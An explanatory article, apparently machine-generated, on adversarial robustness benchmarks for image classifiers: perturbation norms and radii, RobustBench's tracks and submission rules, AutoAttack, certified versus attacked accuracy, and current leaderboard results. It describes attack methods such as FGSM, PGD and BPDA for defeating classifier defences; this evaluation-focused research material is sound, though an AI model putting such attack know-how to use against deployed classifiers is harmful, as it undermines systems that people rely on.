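# Adversarial robustness benchmarks for image classifiers and how they set the perturbation radius

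## What a robustness benchmark measures

An adversarial robustness benchmark is a standard test for image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An ordinary test counts how many pictures in a fixed collection the classifier names correctly. A robustness benchmark defines a small region of slightly altered versions around each picture, and counts the picture as a success only if the classifier names every version in the region correctly. Researchers began to build such tests after 2013, when it emerged that neural networks with excellent ordinary scores could change their answers after alterations too faint for a person to notice. People have to choose the region's shape and size, and a score means little unless both are reported.

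### Images, classifiers and datasets

For a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image has three per pixel (red, green and blue), which files usually store as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Benchmarks divide these by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. An image of 32 by 32 pixels gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and one of 224 by 224 pixels gives 150,528. Write $x$ for the list. A classifier is then a function $f$ that turns $x$ into one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score:

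$$F(x) = \arg\max_c f(x)_c$$

In nearly all of this work, $f$ is a neural network, a long chain of weighted sums with weights set by training and a simple non-linear step after each sum.

Most of the test images come from four collections:

- MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, of which 10,000 are for testing.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them cat, ship and truck. Its test set, as its co-creator Krizhevsky documents in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, contains exactly 1,000 images of each class.
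- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, spread over 100 classes.
- ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs. Its competition version uses 1,000 classes with one correct label per photograph, and the 2012 edition came to 1,431,167 annotated images by the count of Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Many classifiers take these photographs in at 224 by 224 pixels.

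### Four ways to measure a change

Subtract the original image from the altered one, value by value, and the result $\delta = x' - x$ is the perturbation. To limit it, a benchmark needs a rule that turns the whole list of differences into one number for its size. Such a rule is a norm, and the usual ones come from a single formula:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 or 2 gives the l1 and l2 norms, and letting $p$ grow without limit gives l-infinity. The l0 "norm" is a plain count of the values that changed. (Strictly it is no norm at all, since doubling a perturbation leaves its l0 size where it was, but everybody calls it one.)

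If a colour pixel's red value rises by 0.03, its green value falls by 0.04 and its blue value does not change, then $\delta = (0.03, -0.04, 0)$.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of this perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | how many values changed | 2 |
| l1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
| l2 | Euclidean length | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 |
| l-infinity | largest single change | 0.04 |

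The l0 size of a perturbation depends on what is counted. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count pixels, so the l0 size here is 1 by their count. Anyone comparing l0 figures across papers has to check which count each one uses.

Which of two perturbations is larger also depends on the norm. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 gives an l-infinity size of 0.01, a quarter of the size of the single-pixel change. The l2 size is about 0.55, eleven times larger than that of the single-pixel change.

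### The ball and the two accuracies

A benchmark fixes a norm and a radius $\varepsilon$, and admits every image whose distance from the original is at most that radius. This set is the ball around $x$:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x'_j \le 1 \text{ for every } j\,\}$$

The second condition, which Croce and Hein (2020) include in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, excludes inputs that are not valid images. The threat model consists of the norm, the radius, and what the attacker knows. In the most widely used benchmark, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights.

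Let $y$ be the correct label of $x$. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ in the ball with $F(x') \neq y$. For a test set of $n$ labelled images, two scores follow:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : F(x_i) = y_i\,\}$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : F(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)\,\}$$

The perturbation ball around an image includes the image itself, so an image that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation also fails the robust test. Robust accuracy therefore never exceeds clean accuracy. The two are equal at radius zero, and under a fixed norm, robust accuracy falls or stays level as the radius grows.

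Robust accuracy is a worst-case score because the classifier must be right for every allowed perturbation of an image, so it can be much lower than average accuracy over those perturbations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the 2013 paper that gave adversarial examples their name, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Perturbations about one sixteenth as strong, computed to cause errors, reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Testing a classifier on randomly altered images therefore reveals almost nothing about its robust accuracy.

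The formula for robust accuracy also uses the original image's label $y$ for every image in the ball, which is valid only if they all still belong to that class. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues take their radii from earlier literature and assume that they meet this condition.

### The same answer and the right answer

Papers use the word "robust" for two different properties, and the difference is easy to miss. One of them is local consistency, meaning that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the ball:

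$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)$$

A classifier's prediction can stay the same under every perturbation within the radius and still be wrong. A program that always returns "cat" never changes its prediction, whatever the image, radius or norm. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%, because exactly 1,000 of the 10,000 test images are cats.

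The other property, which robust accuracy counts, is correctness throughout the ball. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier "robust" at an image if its answer is constant throughout the ball and "astute" if its answer is also correct. Few other papers use the word "astute". Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define local robustness as constancy, and so does *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). But *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls a network "adversarially robust" if it scores the correct class above every other class throughout the ball. The quickest way to tell which property a paper means is to check whether its formula includes the correct label, $y$.

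Suppose a classifier labels 8,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, and on 5,000 of those its answer stays the same throughout the perturbation ball. On another 600 images, its answer is wrong and stays the same throughout the ball. Clean accuracy is then 85%, robust accuracy is 50%, and the classifier is locally consistent on 56% of images. Reporting the 56% as robustness would count the 600 wrong answers as successes.

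If a classifier labels the original image correctly, its prediction is constant within the perturbation radius exactly when it is correct throughout that radius. A tool can therefore prove constancy without using the label, and the evaluator then discards the images where the constant prediction is wrong.

### Why nobody computes the number exactly

Checking every image in the ball is infeasible. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can stay the same or move up or down by 1/255, the ball contains up to $3^{3072}$ images, a number with 1,466 digits. An exact answer therefore requires reasoning about the function itself.

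Finding the exact worst case over an l-infinity ball is hard for the most common kind of network, whose non-linear step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we fix which units pass their input through and which output zero, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, whose worst value over the ball is routine to compute. But $n$ units have $2^n$ such patterns. The networks on which researchers first seriously tried exact checking, a set of 45 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 units each, which gives $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, patterns per network.

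Some algorithms avoid checking most of the activation patterns. The one in *Reluplex* (2017) first ignores the ReLU conditions and solves the linear part, then uses the bounds it derives to show that many units can only be in one state. Its companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), reports that this handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. But *Reluplex* also proves that the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that even for ReLU networks only four units wide, checking a property for every permitted input is coNP-complete (the "for every" counterpart of NP-complete). These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier to verify, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification* describes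 scaling past a few million neurons as still a challenge.

So evaluators close in on robust accuracy from two sides. An attack is a search for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the image has failed for certain. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have been poor. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certifier works from the other direction and tries to prove that the ball contains no adversarial example. Mangal and colleagues call it sound if it never gives a certificate it should not, and complete if every refusal comes with an actual adversarial example. Most practical certifiers are incomplete, so a refusal can simply mean that the proof did not go through. Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof of correctness throughout the ball exists, is a lower bound:

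$$\text{certified accuracy} \ \le\ \text{robust accuracy} \ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

If 42 of 100 images are proven robust and an attack breaks 45 others, the remaining 13 are undecided, so robust accuracy lies between 42% and 55%.

Either bound can be loose. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote better attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, which showed that the earlier attacks had given a valid but nearly worthless upper bound. Lower bounds are also often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues judge that upper bounds are typically much tighter and report only those, using a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack.

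### From the nearest error to a fixed radius

The first formulation had no radius in it. Szegedy and colleagues took an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$ and asked for the smallest perturbation that produces that class:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x + r) = l \ \text{ and } x + r \text{ a valid image}$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) says that the smallest perturbation that changes a network's label for an image is hard to compute exactly, so it uses a general-purpose optimiser to approximate it. For every network and image tested, this method produced an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a set of barely altered pictures "ostrich".

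In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fixed the size of the perturbation and asked how much damage it could do. A weighted sum is enough to explain the damage. If a score is $w^\top x$, the most harmful perturbation with l-infinity size $\varepsilon$ moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score shifts by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of values in the image while the l-infinity size stays at $\varepsilon$, so thousands of tiny changes add up to a large change in the score.

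For a two-class linear classifier, the worst perturbation within the radius can be calculated exactly, and so can robust accuracy. One such classifier, which separated handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of images perturbed at radius 0.25. For a neural network, the same method is an approximation. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss (a number that is high when the network is wrong) with respect to the image, then moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in one step, according to the gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make an ImageNet network label a panda as a gibbon at a radius of 0.007. They also included such images in the training of an MNIST network, which reduced its error rate on them at radius 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%.

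Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled images and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

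In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and in the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that make that loss low on average. Adversarial training alternates between the two, attacking each batch of images and then adjusting the weights on the attacked versions. For the inner step, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient-sign steps and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

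Whether PGD comes near the maximum loss within the perturbation ball has to be tested by experiment. Madry et al. restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They took this as strong evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they ran. This figure is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it.

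The formula does not specify $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues wanted it to capture which images look alike to people. They chose the l-infinity ball because recent work had treated it as a natural choice, and left fuller notions of similarity to future research.

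## Picking a benchmark: the standard ones and their rules

Robustness scores are comparable only if research groups use the same set of allowed perturbations. Most groups therefore copy the settings of RobustBench, the benchmark of Croce and colleagues. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's public leaderboard in July 2026.

### The standard settings

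RobustBench has four tracks with an attacker, each with a fixed dataset, norm and radius: l-infinity at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, l-infinity at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, l2 at 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and l-infinity at 4/255 on ImageNet. A radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Separate tracks for ordinary image corruptions such as fog have no attacker and no radius. Croce and colleagues also announced an l2 radius for CIFAR-100, but that track had no entries in their 2021 count, and Bunzel's list of tracks does not include it.

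These radii are far beyond what an ordinary network can withstand. The standardly trained networks that Croce and colleagues list for reference correctly label 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 76.52% of clean ImageNet images, but the accuracy of both falls to 0.00% under attack.

Papers from late 2026 still use the same settings. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) tests a low-compute form of adversarial training at 8/255 with AutoAttack, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet for which RobustBench has no ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) takes 17 of its ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench and uses 4/255. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own ImageNet ranking, also uses 4/255 and the same sample of 5,000 images.

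RobustBench has no track for the l1 norm, or for l2 on ImageNet, but both have customary radii. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use these in *Adversarial Frontiers* as reference values for AutoAttack, alongside the RobustBench radii. They give no reference value for l0, where AutoAttack offers no baseline, and they point out that the available benchmarks do not cover sparse perturbations, which change few values.

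| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 8/255 | RobustBench; Scionis and colleagues; *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 0.5 | RobustBench; Scionis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l1 | 12 | Scionis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 8/255 | RobustBench; *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* |
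| Tiny-ImageNet | l-infinity | 8/255 | *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* |
| ImageNet | l-infinity | 4/255 | RobustBench; *EasyRobust*; Scionis and colleagues; *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* |
| ImageNet | l2 | 3.0 | Scionis and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l1 | 40 | Scionis and colleagues |

Some entries use slightly different values. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, notes beside three entries list a radius of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, but these entries are ranked with the rest.

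### Earlier benchmarks

Croce and colleagues designed their rules in response to faults they saw in earlier benchmarks. Their list is one project's account of its rivals, but most of the points are easy to check against how those benchmarks worked.

The oldest benchmarks were the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges. Mądry's group put its trained networks online, invited anyone to attack them, and ranked the attacks. Researchers began routinely testing new attacks on these networks and on two from Zhang and colleagues. By 2021 the best two attacks on the CIFAR-10 network differed by 0.03 percentage points, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had, in effect, been tuned to a couple of familiar defences. The challenges also didn't accept new defences. The 2017 NeurIPS competition and its 2018 successor did, but only until a deadline, so their results recorded the best methods of that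 year and then went out of date.

DEEPSEC, a benchmark by Ling and colleagues, tried many attacks against many defences. Carlini objected that it averaged its results over the attacks. If five weak attacks each leave a classifier at 90% accuracy and a sixth leaves it at 0%, the average is 75% but the robust accuracy is 0%. Carlini also objected that DEEPSEC used excessively large perturbations and tested models under threat models they had not been trained for.

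RobustML was a website that listed the claims made for each defence alongside outsiders' attempts to refute them. It ran no attacks itself, and outsiders did not submit evaluations often enough to keep it current. Dong and colleagues (2020) ran a common set of attacks on three l-infinity and two l2 defences for CIFAR-10. But they left out some of the strongest attacks and defences, and in a few cases reported higher robustness than the original papers. An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, so a result above the published one adds no information.

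RobustBench has no closing date for submissions. It runs the same strong combination of attacks on every entry and counts an image as a failure if any one of them succeeds. It uses the threat models that the submitted networks were trained for. Like RobustML, it also accepts outside evaluations, but only to supplement its own.

### From submission to score

To enter a model, its developers open a request on the project's code page and fill in a template. They must share the trained weights and have a public paper that describes the method. They run a supplied function that measures clean accuracy and then applies AutoAttack at the track's radius, on all 10,000 CIFAR test images or on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. The function saves both scores to a file, and the developers add the rest by hand, including the robust accuracy reported in their paper. The maintainers then repeat the standard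 evaluation.

Developers who want to keep their weights private can email them to the maintainers. The model then appears on the leaderboard but not in the Model Zoo, the collection of networks that anyone can download with two lines of code. An entry submitted without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified, and the maintainers may delete it later.

Rerunning published defences under the same attack changed many of their reported numbers. An early copy of RobustBench's front page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, shows the leaderboard in late 2020. Mądry and colleagues had measured 46% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 network, and the entry for their paper is slightly lower, at 44.04%. Four defences further down, two of them from papers at major conferences, score between 0.00% and 1.35%, below the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every image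 the same label.

AutoAttack is fixed, so a designer can, deliberately or by accident, build a defence that it handles badly. One safeguard is a built-in warning that compares its components. Three of the four use the network's gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. An attacker with less information should not do better, so if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond the gradient attacks' result, the software warns that the score may be too high. The rule came from a single case, in which Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% for their network and AutoAttack measured 18.50%, with Square Attack responsible for more than ten points of the drop. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

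The other safeguard is a column headed "best known robust accuracy", which gives the lowest robust accuracy found by any evaluation, whether by AutoAttack, the model's developers or an outsider with a better attack. RobustBench ranks its CIFAR-100 table by this column. It differs from the AutoAttack column for four of the 38 entries, by at most 0.11 points for three of them and by 2.53 points for the fourth, enough to drop that model from first place.

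### The models it turns away

Croce and colleagues require that a classifier generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, always give the same output for the same image, and not solve an optimization problem while classifying. They set these rules because models that break them often withstand the standard attacks without being much harder to fool.

If a classifier first rounds each colour value to the nearest tenth, raising a value from 0.41 to 0.42 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. The classifier is still easy to fool, because moving a value from 0.44 to 0.46 changes the rounded value. An attacker can get around the rounding with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real classifier forwards but replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. However,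 someone has to choose the approximation for each defence, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence that reached competitive robustness through zero gradients alone, so their benchmark lost little by excluding such defences.

Randomness in a classifier makes its robust accuracy ambiguous and attacks on it less reliable. Suppose a classifier adds random noise to each image and, for every image in the ball, answers correctly 90% of the time. An attacker who tries one image sees an error with probability 10%, while one who tries 100 images sees at least one error with probability 99.997%. Whether the classifier is robust at that image depends on how many tries count, which the formula for robust accuracy does not specify. The usual attack on such models averages the gradient over many random draws, but this is not always enough.

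An optimization loop is a search that the classifier runs on every image. For instance, it may search for the closest picture that a generative model can produce, then classify that picture instead of the original. A gradient-based attack has to differentiate through every step of the search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation.

These rules mostly disadvantage randomised classifiers, some of which have proofs of robustness. A deterministic network with a proof may enter, but the leaderboard scores it by attack like any other. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomised methods can offer real guarantees and that the restrictions can bias the leaderboard. They promise to lift the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models. They judged a smaller table with trustworthy numbers more useful than a complete one with inflated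 numbers.

Running AutoAttack alone may overstate the robustness of purification defences. These defences add random noise to an image, then use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) lists one such defence at 77.08% accuracy under AutoAttack and 49.22% under PGD. AutoAttack was the stronger attack on an ordinary adversarially trained network in the same comparison, which scored 66.10% under AutoAttack and 68.66% under PGD. The purification defence's PGD figure has an asterisk, so the two runs may have followed different procedures. But if both are valid attacks on the same defence, its robust accuracy is at most about 49%, and a leaderboard that ran only AutoAttack would have ranked it above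 all its current models.

A defence by Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, raises a similar problem without using noise. It classifies an image by its distance to a typical point for each class, and it partly recomputes those points from the network's first guesses on the current batch of images. These guesses are discrete and can flip abruptly, so gradients computed through them mislead an attacker. Wang recognised that a naive test would overstate the defence's robustness and wrote a new protocol that runs AutoAttack against several stand-in models. The protocol is careful, but Wang designed both the defence and its test, so the result can't be compared with leaderboard scores until others have attacked the defence too.

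### The tracks without an attacker

The common-corruptions tracks measure accuracy on images with blur, noise, fog and similar damage, at five levels of severity. The score is the plain average over all types and levels. The tracks include no search for the worst case, and the damage is usually easy to see. The score is therefore much closer to clean accuracy on bad photographs than to robust accuracy, and results tables should always list corruption scores and robust accuracy in separate columns.

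| Dataset | Best entry | Standardly trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.78% | 73.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.08% | not listed |
| ImageNet | 67.55% | 39.48% |

Adversarial training only sometimes improves accuracy on the corruption tracks. Croce and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and training recipe but different norms. The l2 version gets 88.23% on corrupted images and the l-infinity version 82.82%, both well above the standard network. But on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, a standard network kept 74.4% accuracy, while three l-infinity-trained networks got 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. On ImageNet, an l-infinity-trained network averages 36.09%, below the standard network's 39.48%. A model chosen from the l-infinity track could therefore do worse in bad weather than a standard one.

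Image preprocessing also affects the ranking. Until May 2022, the evaluation code resized and cropped ImageNet images that were already the right size. Removing that step swapped the top two entries. That same month, the maintainers added a second ImageNet set, 3D Common Corruptions, which uses scene geometry to produce more realistic corruptions and can expose models that overfit the original ones. The ranking still uses the original set.

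### Where the leaderboards stand

Bunzel ranks the models by their AutoAttack scores, and a network with an add-on called MeanSparse leads each of the four attacker tracks. Croce and colleagues publish a table with lower figures for the same four networks. On CIFAR-100, where the leaderboard shows both scores side by side, the lower figures are the "best known" ones, and the same presumably holds on the other tracks. MeanSparse doesn't lead any track when the models are ranked by the lower figures. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

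| Track | Models | Best by AutoAttack alone (MeanSparse) | The same network, lower published figure | Best by the lower figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 93.60% / 75.28% | 93.60% / 73.10% | 93.68% / 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% / 87.28% | 95.51% / 84.33% | 95.54% / 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% / 44.78% | 75.13% / 42.25% | 75.22% / 42.66% |
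| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% / 62.12% | 78.80% / 58.92% | 78.62% / 59.68% |

*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step, added to a network after training, that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. This removes small changes to those values, but it also makes the gradient zero within that range, which brings the method close to the kind of model the rules exclude. Its developers therefore wrote an adapted version of PGD. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this attack was more effective than plain PGD, but they judged that a significant gain in robustness remained.

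The CIFAR-100 result on RobustBench is less convincing. Adding MeanSparse to a network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%. A later test combined BPDA with the same iterative attacks that AutoAttack contains and brought the modified network down to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's best known 42.66%. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the test doesn't show that MeanSparse does harm, but it does remove the measured gain. On CIFAR-10, 73.71% is a better figure for the record than 75.28%. It belongs to a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024. However, the table with the lower figures covers only 75 of the 98 CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, because some never entered the Model Zoo.

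The difference between neighbouring ranks often means little. The top two ImageNet entries, at 59.68% and 59.56%, differ by six images out of 5,000. Many entries are also closely related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* drew on the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models but dropped seven because they were the same as, smaller versions of, or built on top of two networks already in the study. The "extra data" column does not count generated images, so the CIFAR-100 leader is marked as using no extra data even though it trained with 50 million generated images, a thousand times the size of the dataset's own training set.

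The leaderboard is also out of date. Bunzel found that its newest model dates from 2024, and at least one stronger result from that year is missing from the ImageNet table of Croce and colleagues. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on more than a billion images from the web. Under AutoAttack, the model beat the previous ImageNet records by 11.4 points in l-infinity, 14.2 in l2 and 12.9 in l1. If the earlier l-infinity record was the 59.56% entry from 2023, the new one is about 71%, more than ten points above the leaderboard's best ImageNet score.

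## Choosing the distance norm

How much a radius lets an attacker change an image depends on the norm and on the number of values in the image. On CIFAR-10, the customary l2 radius of 0.5 is about sixteen times the l-infinity radius of 8/255, but it allows smaller changes to each value when the attacker spreads them evenly over the whole image.

### What each norm lets an attacker change

An l-infinity attacker saves nothing by leaving a value alone, so the usual result is a faint grain over the whole picture.

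An l2 radius limits the sum of the squared changes. At radius 0.5 that sum can be at most 0.25, so an attacker can change one value by half its range, 254 values by 8/255 each, or all 3,072 by 2.3/255 each. An l1 radius limits the sum of the absolute changes. One change of 0.5 adds as much to the l1 sum as 50 changes of 0.01, but as much to the l2 sum as 2,500 of them, so l1 is far more lenient towards a few strong changes. An l0 radius limits only how many values change, so each changed value can go all the way from black to white.

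A gradient attack therefore takes a different step under each norm. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and let $e_k$ be a list with 1 in position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. The steps of size $\varepsilon$ that raise the loss fastest are

$$\delta_\infty = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta_1 = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\,e_k \ \text{ with } k = \arg\max_i |g_i|$$

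The l1 step puts the whole change on a single value. In practice, attackers divide it among several values, those with the largest gradients, and skip any that would leave the valid range, as *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) describes. An l0 attacker has to choose which values to change, a combinatorial problem that ordinary optimisation handles badly. In the paper's CIFAR-10 examples, the l2 images look identical to the originals, while the l1 images have stray bright pixels. In one l1 image, a horse's back legs have also faded out.

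### Converting between norms and image sizes

For an image with $d$ values, every perturbation satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left side is an equality when only one value changes, and the right side is an equality when all values change by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55.4, so an l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows an l2 size of up to 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74. On ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{150528}$ is about 388, so a radius of 4/255 allows an l2 size of up to 6.09. The table lists the same conversion for all the customary radii.

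| Dataset and radius | Change per value if spread evenly | Largest change to one value | Largest l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 127.5/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l1 12 | 1.0/255 | 255/255 | 3.46 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 6.09 |
| ImageNet, l2 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 255/255 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, l1 40 | 0.07/255 | 255/255 | 6.32 |

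Real attacks come close to these limits. Tran and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of l2 size, of 30.75 for AutoAttack's l-infinity images on CIFAR-10. This corresponds to an l2 size of about 1.6, while their radius of 0.03 allows at most 1.66.

How strict a radius is can depend on the size of the image. Suppose someone enlarges a CIFAR-10 image and its perturbation to 224 by 224 by turning each pixel into a 7 by 7 block of identical pixels. Both look the same as before, and the perturbation's l-infinity size is unchanged, but its l2 size is 7 times larger and its l1 size 49 times larger. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 radii of 8/255 (l-infinity), 0.5 (l2) and 12 (l1) correspond to 8/255, 3.5 and 588 on ImageNet. The customary ImageNet radii are 4/255, 3.0 and 40, so the l1 radius is by far the strictest limit on the attacker in relative terms,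 at about one fifteenth of the size-matched value.

Tran and colleagues halved all three of their CIFAR radii for ImageNet, which makes sense for l-infinity but very little for l2. An l2 radius of 0.25 on ImageNet, spread evenly over the image, is only 0.16/255 per value. AutoAttack at that radius lowered the accuracy of three adversarially trained ImageNet networks by 2.6 to 5.2 points, while at l2 0.5 on CIFAR-10 it lowered the accuracy of three such networks by 24 to 25 points. The networks differ, so the gap isn't all due to the radius, but the ImageNet figures are not evidence of greater robustness.

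### How l-infinity became the default

The first adversarial examples used l2. Goodfellow and colleagues switched to l-infinity, arguing that because an 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, a sensible classifier should not respond to a perturbation smaller than that at every pixel value. This justifies a radius of only up to 1/255, an eighth of the radius now used on CIFAR-10. For their radius of 0.25 on MNIST, they argued instead that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people can easily read them with that much noise. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of l-infinity reasonable but arbitrary, since what people notice also depends on how many pixels change.

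*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a better defence of l-infinity. People have labelled only the test images, and the ball extends each label to nearby images. A good norm therefore has a ball that can grow large before it reaches a different class. Goodfellow compared real MNIST digits of different classes with a digit under heavy random noise, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s.

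| Pair of images | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 and the same 4 with random noise | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair by l2 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair by l-infinity | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |

The noisy 4 is further from the original in l2 distance than a real 9 is. An l2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 would also include some 9s, which would be labeled as 4s. The l-infinity norm orders them correctly, because an attacker who can't change any pixel by much can't draw or erase a stroke. Goodfellow mainly criticized l2, and he accepted that l0 and l1 can do better in other examples.

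Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already objected to an earlier comparison of this kind. It set an l-infinity radius of $\varepsilon$ against an l2 radius of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The l2 ball then contains the whole l-infinity ball and is vastly larger, so of course it contains more problem images. They proposed comparing balls of equal volume, which for large $d$ means an l2 radius of

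$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi e}}\;\varepsilon\sqrt{d} \approx 0.48\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

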